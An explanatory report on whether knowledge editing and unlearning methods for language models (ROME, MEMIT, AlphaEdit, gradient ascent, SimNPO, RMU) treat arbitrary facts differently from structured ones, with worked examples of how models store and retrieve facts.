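# Does knowledge editing work worse for arbitrary facts than for structured ones?

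## What makes a fact arbitrary or structured?

A large language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Some of those facts go out of date, some were always wrong, and some are private or dangerous. Two families of methods try to deal with such facts without retraining the model from scratch. *Knowledge editing* changes a model so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, while *unlearning* changes it so that it no longer contains, or at least no longer outputs, chosen knowledge.

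Researchers usually report how well an editing or unlearning method does on average over many facts, which can hide differences between kinds of fact. A stranger's birthday is an *arbitrary fact* because a model can't infer it from anything else it knows. The language people speak in a small French town is a *structured fact* because it mostly follows from the town's being in France. To judge from an experiment whether editing and unlearning work worse for arbitrary facts than for structured ones, one first has to know what an edit is, how people score it, and exactly what "arbitrary" means.

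### Changing one fact

Both fields mostly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation and changes the object. For example, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tries several methods of changing (Pierre Curie, area of work, physics) to (Pierre Curie, area of work, medicine) in the model GPT-2 XL, and looks at what the model writes after each edit.

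*Efficacy* is whether the edit works on its own prompt. After the edit, the model should complete "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine". *Generalisation* is whether the edit carries over to rewordings of that prompt. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) with a limit on how much each weight can change failed this test. Given a sentence that opened with "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", the model still wrote about radium. *Locality* is whether unrelated facts stay the same. Before the edit, the model gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. After a method called MEND was used to edit the fact about Curie, the model gave medicine as Millikan's field too.

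Meng and colleagues scored edits by comparing probabilities. For efficacy, the edited model had to give the new object a higher probability than the old one, and for generalisation it had to do the same when the prompt was reworded. For locality, the old object had to remain more probable for neighbouring subjects that truly have it. Plain fine-tuning scored 100% on efficacy and 88% on generalisation, but only 40% on locality, where the unedited model had scored 78%. Efficacy alone would not have revealed that drop. The figures date from 2022 and a small model, but *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses the same three measures under the names reliability, generality and locality.

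The three measures leave out the facts that *should* change along with the edited one. For example, if Lyon became the capital of France, the Eiffel Tower would no longer be in the capital (*KnowledgeSmith*, 2025). In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues built a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test for such consequences. They found that the editing methods of the time often changed the target fact but not the facts that followed from it. An arbitrary fact has few or no such consequences, so this kind of failure mostly affects facts with some structure around them.

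The standard framework for unlearning, described in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), splits the training data into a *forget set* and a *retain set*. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had trained on the retain set alone. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls the two possible failures under-forgetting, where the fact resurfaces when someone rewords the question, and over-forgetting, where unrelated knowledge is also lost. These resemble poor generalisation and poor locality in knowledge editing.

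A model can often infer a structured fact from related ones, which makes the retraining standard awkward for such facts. If we delete every sentence that calls Curie a physicist and train a new model on the rest, the training data will still mention radium and a Nobel Prize in Physics, so the model will very likely answer "physics" when asked for her field. An unlearned model that gives the same answer meets the retraining standard, but whoever asked for the fact to be removed is unlikely to be satisfied. The problem doesn't arise with a stranger's birthday, because a model that wasn't trained on the date has no way to infer it.

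### Memorisation, generalisation and rules of thumb

The most useful account of the difference comes from *Fact Finding*, a series of posts by a Google DeepMind team (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023). The team spent months trying to explain how one model looks up which of three sports an athlete plays, and largely gave up. In a later post, they asked whether they had failed because of the task itself.

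Their answer depends on how much earlier examples help with new ones. In a *pure memorisation* task, earlier examples help only by showing how common each answer is overall (the base rates). Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does little to help someone name Donovan Mitchell's team. In a *generalisation* task, the earlier examples contain rules that also help with new ones.

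The team put the same point in terms of features. A *microfeature* describes an input so specifically that it fits only one example or a small cluster of closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A *macrofeature* is a general description that many examples share, such as "first name is George". Macrofeatures can be irrelevant to the task. For example, you can tell almost nothing about an athlete's sport from the first name George. A pure memorisation task has no *relevant* macrofeatures. If points scattered over a sheet of paper are each coloured red or blue at random, the colours have to be memorised point by point. If the points are instead coloured in a checkerboard of nine squares, the square a point falls in is a macrofeature that determines its colour, even for points nobody has seen before.

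The team calls the case between these *memorisation with rules of thumb*. For example, you can form most English plurals by adding an "s", but you have to memorise "children". Their other example is closer to this report's topic. Suppose each point on a sheet has a colour and a shape, and its position predicts neither, but blue points are nearly always circles and red points are nearly always crosses. You still have to memorise the colours, but once you have, you can predict nearly all the shapes. Structured facts are usually structured in this way, because you can predict them from *other facts about the same subject*.

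Many real facts seem to belong in this middle region. Even the athletes fit there, since the last piece of a name predicts the sport a little better than chance, perhaps because names partly reflect where a person comes from. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such clues alone would never give decent accuracy. Arbitrary and structured are therefore ends of a scale, and one network has to handle facts all along it. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) bases a theory on this, treating both learning the rule and storing the exceptions as essential to the task.

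Researchers already use the word "arbitrary" in work on hallucination, the tendency of models to produce plausible falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, contrasted arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday, with systematic ones, such as 572 being less than 120,523. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, formally defined arbitrary facts as those where each question's correct answer is chosen at random from equally likely possibilities, independently of every other question. They prove that after its first stage of training, a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

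That theorem is about learning facts and doesn't directly apply to changing them. The definition is also stricter than editing research needs, because a fact can be arbitrary even when some answers are more common than others. But the definition captures well that arbitrary facts are independent of each other, so knowing any number of them gives no evidence about another.

### Four properties that often travel together

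In everyday speech, an "arbitrary" fact also sounds obscure, isolated, and like one of many possibilities. These are three separate properties, and each is distinct from predictability. Obscurity relates to *fact frequency*, which is how often the subject and object occur together in the training data. Isolation relates to how many connections a fact has to other facts. The number of possibilities is the size of the *answer set*, the objects a relation can take, which is small for an athlete's sport and open-ended for a book's author. An experiment that compares "easy" facts with "hard" ones may well have changed predictability and all three of these properties at once.

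A fact's predictability is distinct from how often it appears in text. No rule produces Einstein's birthday, 14 March, so it is as arbitrary as a stranger's, but it appears all over the web, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get facts like it wrong. Hardly anyone has written down which language people speak in a particular French hamlet, but anyone can infer it.

Invented biographies give the cleanest case for separating predictability from the size of the answer set. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies that each gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. A program drew every attribute independently at random except the working city, which is where the employer has its headquarters. With 263 employers, the answer set for the working city can be large, but the employer determines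 the answer. In the Google DeepMind experiment, an athlete's sport has only three possible answers, but there is almost nothing to infer it from. Allen-Zhu and Li also varied frequency while keeping the facts equally random. Models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit when trained on each fact 100 times.

Connections are harder to define because researchers count them differently. Cohen and colleagues count the facts that would have to change with an edit, and call the total the edit's *severity*. Moving Rome to France would change the Colosseum's country and the local language, among other facts. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would change very little else, despite his fame. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) instead counts how many facts in a graph point to the same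 object, and calls that popularity. The two counts can disagree. Einstein has an enormous number of links, but hardly any of them would change if his birthday moved by a week.

Outside the laboratory, these properties tend to be correlated. Cohen and colleagues expect edits to popular entities to be more severe, and the 2026 paper found that its link count rises with both Wikipedia mentions and page views. A researcher who picks "popular" facts has therefore probably picked frequent and well-connected ones, and can't tell from the result alone whether frequency or connectedness mattered.

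### Predictability in bits

Predictability is the uncertainty that remains about a fact once one knows all the others. Information theory measures it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. Write *O* for the object and *K* for everything else one knows. Then the remaining uncertainty is

H(O | K) = − Σ p(o | K) · log₂ p(o | K),

summed over the answer set. If *n* answers are equally likely this comes to log₂ *n*. One of three sports is 1.58 bits, one of 100 birth years is 6.64 bits, and one of 365 birthdays is 8.51 bits.

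A fact's place on the scale depends on how this remaining uncertainty compares with the uncertainty one would have from base rates alone. The two are equal for an arbitrary fact, because the other facts provide no information about it. For a fully structured fact, the remaining uncertainty is zero.

| Fact | Bits from base rates alone | Bits left given other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport, three equally likely | 1.58 | about 1.58 |
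| Birth year, 100 equally likely | 6.64 | 6.64, or far fewer given a graduation year |
| Birthday, 365 equally likely | 8.51 | 8.51 |
| Working city in the biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li | at most 8.04 | 0 |

The sport has the smallest number in the first column but is still arbitrary. Someone who knows nothing about athletes will guess it correctly a third of the time, and so will someone who has memorised the sport of every *other* athlete. Having few possible answers means there is less to know and a guess is more likely to be right, but it doesn't provide another way to work out the answer. Uneven base rates don't either. If 60% of the athletes played baseball and 20% played each of the other two sports, the uncertainty would fall to 1.37 bits and always guessing baseball would be right 60% of the time, but the fact would be just as arbitrary.

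Partly structured facts fall between arbitrary and fully structured ones. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) built an artificial world in which a person's place of education makes some occupations more likely without guaranteeing them. To illustrate with invented numbers, ten equally likely occupations carry 3.32 bits of uncertainty. If 91% of an architecture school's graduates become architects and 1% enter each of the other nine occupations, knowing that a person went there leaves 0.72 bits.

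Whether a fact is arbitrary depends on what counts as "all the others". Knowing that Einstein was a Pisces narrows his birthday from 365 possibilities to about 30, leaving 4.9 bits of uncertainty, so the birthday could seem structured. The Google DeepMind team excludes such clues because they are consequences of the fact itself. That convention seems sensible for describing a fact, but it has to be stated, because consequences can also help predict the fact they follow from. In the invented biographies, the employer determines the city, but the city also narrows down the employer. If consequences count as other facts, then no fact with informative consequences is purely arbitrary, and predictability and connections are partly the same thing. For unlearning, the remaining consequences matter under either convention because they can reveal the removed fact.

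The other problem is that nobody can compute this quantity for real knowledge. Hase and colleagues ask how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous. Experts could reasonably disagree, and what a given model should conclude depends on what else it believes. Exact values exist only where researchers wrote the dependencies themselves. For real facts, researchers can at best choose questions carefully, as Li (2026) did with the 1,400 in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Li excluded answers that follow from a rule, and also excluded machine-learning researchers because their field is too easy to guess from where they publish. A founding year somewhere in the last 500 or so years still takes about nine bits to specify, and reasoning can't reduce that number.

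Li's results suggest that the distinction between arbitrary and structured facts is real in current models. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer models did not detectably recall more of these arbitrary facts than older ones of the same size, but small new models keep catching up with large old ones on reasoning benchmarks. Better training apparently lets models store structured knowledge in fewer parameters without reducing the number they need for arbitrary facts.

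### Easier to change, or harder?

This distinction can support opposite predictions about editing. One is that arbitrary facts should be easier to change, because little depends on them. Hase and colleagues draw on the philosophy of belief revision, where the easiest thing to learn is something unconnected to one's existing beliefs, since none of them has to change. They also cite the image of a web of beliefs, whose core is harder to overturn than its edges. A stranger's birthday is at the far edge. Curie's field is nearer the middle. After an edit changes it to medicine, the model still has the facts about radium and her physics prize, which support the old answer.

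The Google DeepMind account suggests the opposite. If no relevant macrofeature leads to a fact, an editing method has no shared association to change. Weakening one association between France and French might be enough to make a model forget which language people speak in a thousand French towns, but forgetting a thousand birthdays would take a thousand separate edits. The team was writing about how to interpret networks and made no claim about editing them, so this inference is a conjecture. Editing a shared association also has a drawback, because a change that affects a thousand towns at once will also affect the towns one wanted to leave alone. Arbitrary facts could therefore turn out worse on generalisation and better on locality, which would make both expectations partly right.

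One early result suggests that a fact's links to other facts make it easier to remove. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), facts with many strong links to other facts were easier for a model to recall before unlearning, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. After unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains the model away from the forget set, the same facts were the least likely to survive. The proposed explanation is that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many others in the forget set, so each unlearning step affects it again. But the study scored facts by their connections, and a well-connected fact may also be frequent or predictable.

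## How do models store facts, and how do editing and unlearning change them?

Whether facts share parameters, and so whether changing one disturbs others, depends on how a model stores them in the first place.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts that add to them. *Attention* copies information from earlier tokens to later ones through units called heads. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

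### From a name to an answer

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find which steps matter when a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts it knew and recorded its internal vectors. They then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27% to about 8.5%. They repeated the noisy run while restoring one original vector at a time. Restoring a middle-layer vector at the subject's last token raised the probability by up to 8.7 percentage points on average. Most of this effect came from MLPs, since restoring MLP outputs across several consecutive layers at that token recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more than MLPs at the end of the prompt.

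The athlete study by Nanda and colleagues worked out the steps for one kind of fact. They used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model with 32 layers, and a typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The study covered about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, chosen because the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The team acknowledges that some may have been included because the model guessed correctly by luck.

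First, attention in the first two layers joins the tokens of the athlete's name by copying them to the last one. For a two-token name, the result is nearly the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. Next, in *fact lookup*, the following five MLP layers turn the joined name into a vector that contains the athlete's sport. Finally, in *attribute extraction*, attention heads in the middle and late layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt. Lookup barely depends on the question. When the Google DeepMind team gave the model only a name, they could still read the sport from the name's vector with a small loss of accuracy.

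They checked this account by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with a fixed linear formula, derived from the weights of a single attention head, lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. When they also removed attention from the lookup stage, accuracy was 85% with the five MLP layers alone and up to 94% with later MLP layers included. So the five layers do most of the lookup, but later MLP layers also contribute.

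Pythia is old and the task is narrow, but *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) still gives the same general account of recall, in which MLP layers add a subject's attributes and attention heads later extract the requested one.

### The lookup that resisted explanation

The team had isolated the lookup but couldn't explain how it worked. One difficulty is that it has to respond to the combination of first and last name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that's no reason to think a Michael Duncan would. A lookup that only added up evidence from each part of the name couldn't make this distinction.

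The simplest way for a model to store facts about a person would be to have neurons that each detect a combination of tokens, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and then output everything the model knows about that person. In that case, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. A Google DeepMind team found nine facts that the model knew about him, disabled the neurons in the lookup layers one at a time, and compared the effects on each fact. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts. The one pair with a moderate correlation was the year the NBA drafted him and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years.

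Their other main idea was that the early lookup layers scramble each name into a code unlike any other name's, and later layers look up the code. If so, the sport should be unreadable from the vector until the scrambling is over, but it became gradually easier to read from layer to layer. The layers did break up the additive structure of names, so the team thinks the idea may be partly right.

They also found one neuron that was clearly about baseball, at least among athletes. It was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time, and disabling it made the model noticeably worse on baseball players. Even a nearly arbitrary relation can therefore use some of the same neurons for subjects with the same answer, as hundreds of athletes share the answer "baseball". Such a neuron would be much less useful for a relation with a different answer for each subject.

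The Jordan experiment is mildly encouraging for editing. If different neurons matter for different facts about one person, it should be possible to change one fact without changing the others. But the experiment covers only one athlete, and disabling one neuron at a time can mislead when other neurons compensate. The findings also suggest that there is no small set of neurons to switch off for each fact.

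### Partial answers that add up

Extraction turned out to be less tidy than one head copying one answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", also mainly in Pythia 2.8B. They found several separate contributions that add up to the answer:

- *Subject heads* attend to the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, such as Italy and Rome, largely regardless of the question. One head raised "basketball" even when the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's country.
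- *Relation heads* attend to the words of the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as Italy and Spain, regardless of the subject.
- *Mixed heads* do both.
- The MLPs also raise many of the relation's possible answers.

In an invented example, the subject adds 3 points each to Italy and Rome, and the relation adds 3 points each to Italy and Spain. Italy wins with 6 points, although either contribution alone would have left it tied. The separation between subject and relation contributions may be less clean in larger models, where Chughtai and colleagues found preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject.

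The size of the answer set could matter here. The relation supports every answer in the set before the subject contributes anything. If an edit's new answer is in that set, it already has this support, but so do all the alternatives. There are two alternatives if the answers are three sports, but there could be thousands if they are people's names.

### One linear map for many subjects

After lookup, the subject's vector contains the answer in some form. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how complicated the remaining step is. They tested whether a single formula could replace it for every subject of a relation:

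o ≈ W_r s + b_r

Here *s* is the subject's vector partway through the model, and *o* is the vector that the model converts into its answer. Each relation has its own matrix W_r and vector b_r, which are the same for every subject. If the formula works for "plays the instrument", the same matrix and vector map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Carol Jantsch to the tuba. The team estimated each matrix from eight examples, scaled it to correct its strength, and counted how often the formula's answer matched the model's for other subjects.

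In the model GPT-J, the linear method matched the model's answers more than 60% of the time for almost half of 47 relations. For company CEOs, no linear method matched more than 6% of the model's answers, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The relations with the lowest match rates tended to have people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that these sets of possible answers might be too large for a model to encode linearly in one layer.

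Answer-set size is only part of the explanation. Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test on the newer model Olmo 3 7B and got a match of 87.5% for countries' capitals but 7.5% for people's fathers. Yet every country has its own capital, so capitals don't have a small answer set relative to the number of subjects. Across 28 relations, the average number of subjects that share an answer correlated only weakly with the match rate (0.36, which could be chance). A much better predictor (0.74) was how strongly the subject's vector already pointed to the answer when the prompt was just "[subject] is known for". This fits the results for capitals and fathers, since countries are more closely associated with their capitals than most people are with their fathers.

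The number of possible answers mattered mostly when it was very small or very large. The formula can do well while extracting very little from the subject when there are only two possible answers, as for the gender of a name, but it mostly fails when there are hundreds of nearly unique ones. The scoring also overstates how well the formula does on some relations, because it checks only the first token. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied began with "University", and that word alone counted as a complete answer.

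*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that a good linear formula is much more likely to exist for a relation when its subjects and objects often occur together in the training data. Above some threshold of co-occurrence, one usually appears even early in training. Rohweder and colleagues found that the match rate correlates more strongly with how often the object appears at all (0.57) than with co-occurrence (0.46). These comparisons are between whole relations, so it's hard to say which property is responsible.

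A linear relation is not necessarily a structured one. Athletes' sports are close to arbitrary, yet a linear formula recovers them once lookup is done. Linearity describes only how a model extracts a fact. What the model has to store is affected by how predictable the fact is from other facts.

An editor may still care about linearity. Where the formula holds, one can run it backwards to calculate how the subject's vector must change to produce a new answer *o′*:

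Δs = W_r⁻¹(o′ − o)

Hernandez and colleagues did this with an approximate inverse, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar. Across relations, the success rate of these changes correlated at 0.84 with the formula's match rate. For almost every relation, the changes succeeded more often than the formula matched, so even a rough linear approximation can be enough to steer the answer.

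These changes affect a temporary vector, not the weights. But an edit to the weights must also produce a vector that later layers convert into the new answer. If those layers apply roughly the same map for every wording of a question, one new vector should work for many wordings. Otherwise, the edit may work only on the prompt used to make it. By this reasoning, edits to linear relations would generalise better, though none of these experiments tested it.

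### Building a fact store by hand

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford built MLPs that store facts by design, rather than taking trained models apart. Each fact links a *key*, such as the vector for France, to a *value*, such as the vector for Paris, and these links can be completely arbitrary. The construction first compresses each key into a short code, then expands the code into the value.

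A model can store *F* facts using a number of parameters proportional to *F* log *F*. This is the best possible rate, and trained language models seem to achieve it. The logarithm appears because picking one of *F* values takes log₂ *F* bits. A thousand facts need about 10 bits each and a million need about 20, so a million facts take around 2,000 times as many parameters as a thousand. This calculation assumes that the number of possible answers grows with the number of facts. If each fact were an athlete's sport and there were only three sports, the number of bits per fact wouldn't grow with the number of athletes.

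An MLP also needs more parameters to store some answer sets than others of the same size, because values are harder to tell apart when their vectors are tightly packed. The group's measure of packing predicted storage capacity almost perfectly, both for the MLPs they constructed and for trained MLPs.

A follow-up from 2026 is simpler. Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, write down the weights directly, without any training, and reach the same rate. When such an MLP receives a query *q*, its output is

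MLP(q) = (1/F) Σ vᵢ · K(kᵢ, q),

where vᵢ is the value stored under key kᵢ, and K measures how similar that key is to the query. In other words, the output is an average of *all* the stored values, weighted by similarity. If the query is one of the stored keys, its own value dominates and the rest mostly cancel out. Retrieval even tolerates an inexact query, as long as the error stays below roughly √(d/(F log F)), where *d* is the length of the vectors. At a fixed length, quadrupling the number of facts cuts that tolerance by more than half.

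It is still an open question whether trained language models store facts this way. But the construction shows why facts might be hard to change separately. Even unrelated facts share the same weights, and their keys are never perfectly distinct.

Dugan and colleagues got around this by replacing the whole MLP in a one-layer transformer with one that stored different facts, and the model immediately gave the new answers. When they changed a tenth of the facts, their method scored twice as high as the best existing editing methods. To make it work, they had to freeze parts of attention and remove the connections that let information bypass the MLP, so that no facts could be stored elsewhere. Ordinary language models have no such separation, so editing methods have to change shared weights.

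### ROME, an edit in one matrix

Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), edits a fact in a single middle layer. It treats the MLP's second matrix, *W*, as a memory. The key *k* is the vector that enters this matrix at the subject's last token, and the value *v* is the output the matrix should produce for that key. ROME computes the key by averaging this vector over about 50 short random texts that end with the subject. It finds the value by searching for an output that makes the new answer likely while keeping the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to what it was.

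It then needs a new matrix that maps *k* to *v* and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of *K* be the keys already stored and the columns of *V* their values. The problem is to

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v.

Suppose the old matrix was already the best fit without the new fact. Then WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ summarises the stored keys. Adding the constraint, with a vector *L* of Lagrange multipliers, gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Lkᵀ, and therefore

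Ŵ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

Since Ŵk has to equal *v*, we also get

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The change is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which is what "rank-one" means.

For a small example, let *W* be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then C⁻¹k = (1.33, −0.67) and L = (−0.75, 0.75), so the new matrix is [[0, 0.5], [1, 0.5]]. It maps *k* to *v*, as required. It also changes the output for keys that nobody asked to edit:

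| Key | Similarity to k (cosine) | Change in output | Change if C were the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.8, 0.8) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (−0.2, 0.2) | (−0.6, 0.6) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |

The edit moves the second key half of the way and the third a fifth of the way. Without the correction for *C*, it would move them much further. *C* describes stored keys whose two coordinates tend to be large together, so the correction reduces the edit's effect on keys between the two axes. But it also pushes the key (0, 1) in the opposite direction, even though that key is at right angles to the edited one.

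In general, the output for any other key *q* moves by

(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

and the total squared disturbance over all the stored keys is ‖v − Wk‖² / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The quantity kᵀC⁻¹k is small when *k* points in a direction that many stored keys share. An edit in a crowded direction therefore does more damage than an equally large edit in an empty one.

A fact's connections can enter this calculation through the keys. If related subjects have similar keys, editing one also changes what the layer returns for the others. Facts about the *same* subject are more exposed to this effect, because the key represents only the subject and the relation affects only the value. Pierre Curie's field and his birthplace therefore share a key in the edited layer, and only the check on "Pierre Curie is a" explicitly protects the birthplace.

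Frequency affects the formula through *C*, which ROME estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text. Subjects that appear often have more weight in *C*, so the formula protects them more. The size of the answer set isn't in the formula, but it could affect how far *v* has to be from the old output to make the new answer more probable than the alternatives. A greater distance causes greater side effects. Predictability isn't in the formula either, so if structured and arbitrary facts respond differently to editing, the difference must come from their keys and values or from other layers.

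On 7,500 test edits in GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% on efficacy, 96% on generalisation and 75% on locality. The unedited model scored 78% on locality. ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output when prompted for Seattle's famous landmark.

High scores also don't prove that the old fact is gone. In a reply under his team's first post, Neel Nanda wrote that ROME doesn't really edit facts but inserts "louder facts that drown out the old ones". This fits the additive picture, in which an edit can change the model's answer by outweighing the old contributions without removing them. A well-connected fact may leave more of these contributions behind.

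### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from it, can insert thousands together. It drops the requirement that each new key must map exactly to its value. Instead, it minimises the errors on old and new facts together, which gives the update

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

*K₁* contains the new keys, *R* contains the differences between the desired and current outputs, and *C₀* is the summary of old keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect them.

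In the small example, with *C* in place of *C₀*, this update moves the edited key only 57% of the way to its target, and the key (0.8, 0.6) about 29% of the way. The edit is weaker, but the second key still moves half as far as the first. When a single fact is edited, its key moves s/(1 + s) of the way to the target, where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. A key in a crowded direction therefore gets a weaker edit, whereas ROME would edit it at full strength, with more side effects.

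MEMIT makes up for partial edits by spreading the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first calculates what the subject's vector should be after layer 8. It then targets a sixth of the required change at layer 3, a fifth of what remains at layer 4, and so on, until it targets all of the remainder at layer 8. After each step, MEMIT runs the model again, because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next. With 10,000 edits in GPT-J, efficacy was 99% and generalisation was 89%, while locality fell from 84% before editing to 74%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three.

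AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to prevent side effects altogether. It collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and finds the directions that these keys hardly use. It then multiplies the update by a projection matrix *P*, which removes everything outside those directions. Since PK₀ is approximately zero for the sampled keys *K₀*, the update has almost no effect on them:

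(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀.

A further term protects facts that earlier edits inserted.

In the two-dimensional example, AlphaEdit couldn't make any change because the stored keys use both directions. Real models have thousands of dimensions, many of them nearly unused, but an edit can still act only through the part of the new key that lies in those unused directions. That part is smaller when the subject's key closely resembles the protected ones. How common or well connected a subject is could therefore affect how well an edit works, as well as how much damage it does.

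After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 99% on efficacy and 94% on generalisation, compared with 66% and 65% for MEMIT. Its locality score was 68%, better than MEMIT's 52% but well below the unedited model's 89%. *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee applies to "the specified preserved knowledge". A rarely mentioned fact is less likely to appear in the Wikipedia sample, so it may get less protection.

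### What unlearning methods optimise

Editing methods know which answer they want. Unlearning methods often have only a forget set and a retain set. Most of them adjust the weights θ by gradient descent to

minimise L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ).

The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, weighted by λ. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training. Its forget loss is log p(y | x), the log-probability of the old answer *y* to the question *x*, so minimising it makes the answer less likely. Suppose a model gives an athlete a 90% probability of playing baseball, 6% basketball and 4% football. If we could adjust the scores behind these probabilities directly, one step would lower baseball's score by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, and raise the others by amounts proportional to 0.06 and 0.04. Once baseball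 has fallen to 10%, one step would lower its score nine times as much. The loss has no minimum, so the method keeps lowering the answer's probability long after the model has stopped giving it, and can ruin the model.

Frequency can affect unlearning through the answer's starting probability. If a model has seen a fact so often that it gives the answer a probability of 99%, the first steps of gradient ascent push on the answer's score with a strength of only 0.01. A model that never knew the athlete's sport would give baseball roughly its base rate, but gradient ascent pushes that probability toward zero. The size of the answer set therefore matters too, because when there are only two possible answers, a near-zero probability for one reveals the other.

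*SimNPO* (simple negative preference optimisation) makes the push fade as the model forgets. Its forget loss is

−(2/β) · log σ(−(β/|y|) · log p(y | x) − γ),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and β and γ are settings. The effect is to multiply the gradient-ascent step by a factor that shrinks with the answer's probability. For a one-token answer with β = 2 and γ = 0, the factor is 0.90 when the probability is 90% but only 0.02 when it is 10%. Dividing by |y| stops long answers from getting a different treatment just because the probability of a whole sequence falls with its length. Facts with a high initial probability still get the most attention, which may partly compensate for differences in frequency.

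In both methods, a small step that makes one fact less likely also makes another less likely if their gradients overlap, meaning that changing the same weights in the same way would lower both. The retain loss counteracts this only for facts in the retain set and facts close enough to benefit from them. No general rule can protect an arbitrary fact outside the retain set.

*Refusal training* teaches the model to answer questions about the *forget set* with a refusal such as "I don't know". It uses the ordinary training loss with the refusal as the correct answer, so the loss doesn't include the old answer or the size of its answer set. The model can lower this loss by changing what happens after lookup, leaving the stored fact intact. Whether the forget set has a pattern matters more. If the set covers everything about one topic, the model can learn a rule about when to refuse, but if it's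 a random list of people, the model has to memorise the list.

*RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on the vectors inside the model instead of its answers. It picks a random direction *u* and a length *c*, and trains a few layers to minimise

‖h(x) − c·u‖² on forget text, plus α · ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on retain text.

Here h(x) is the model's vector for a token at a chosen layer, h₀(x) is the original model's vector for the same token, and α sets the weight of the retain text. The first term replaces vectors with noise, so that later layers have nothing useful to extract. The second term keeps the vectors for the retain text as they were.

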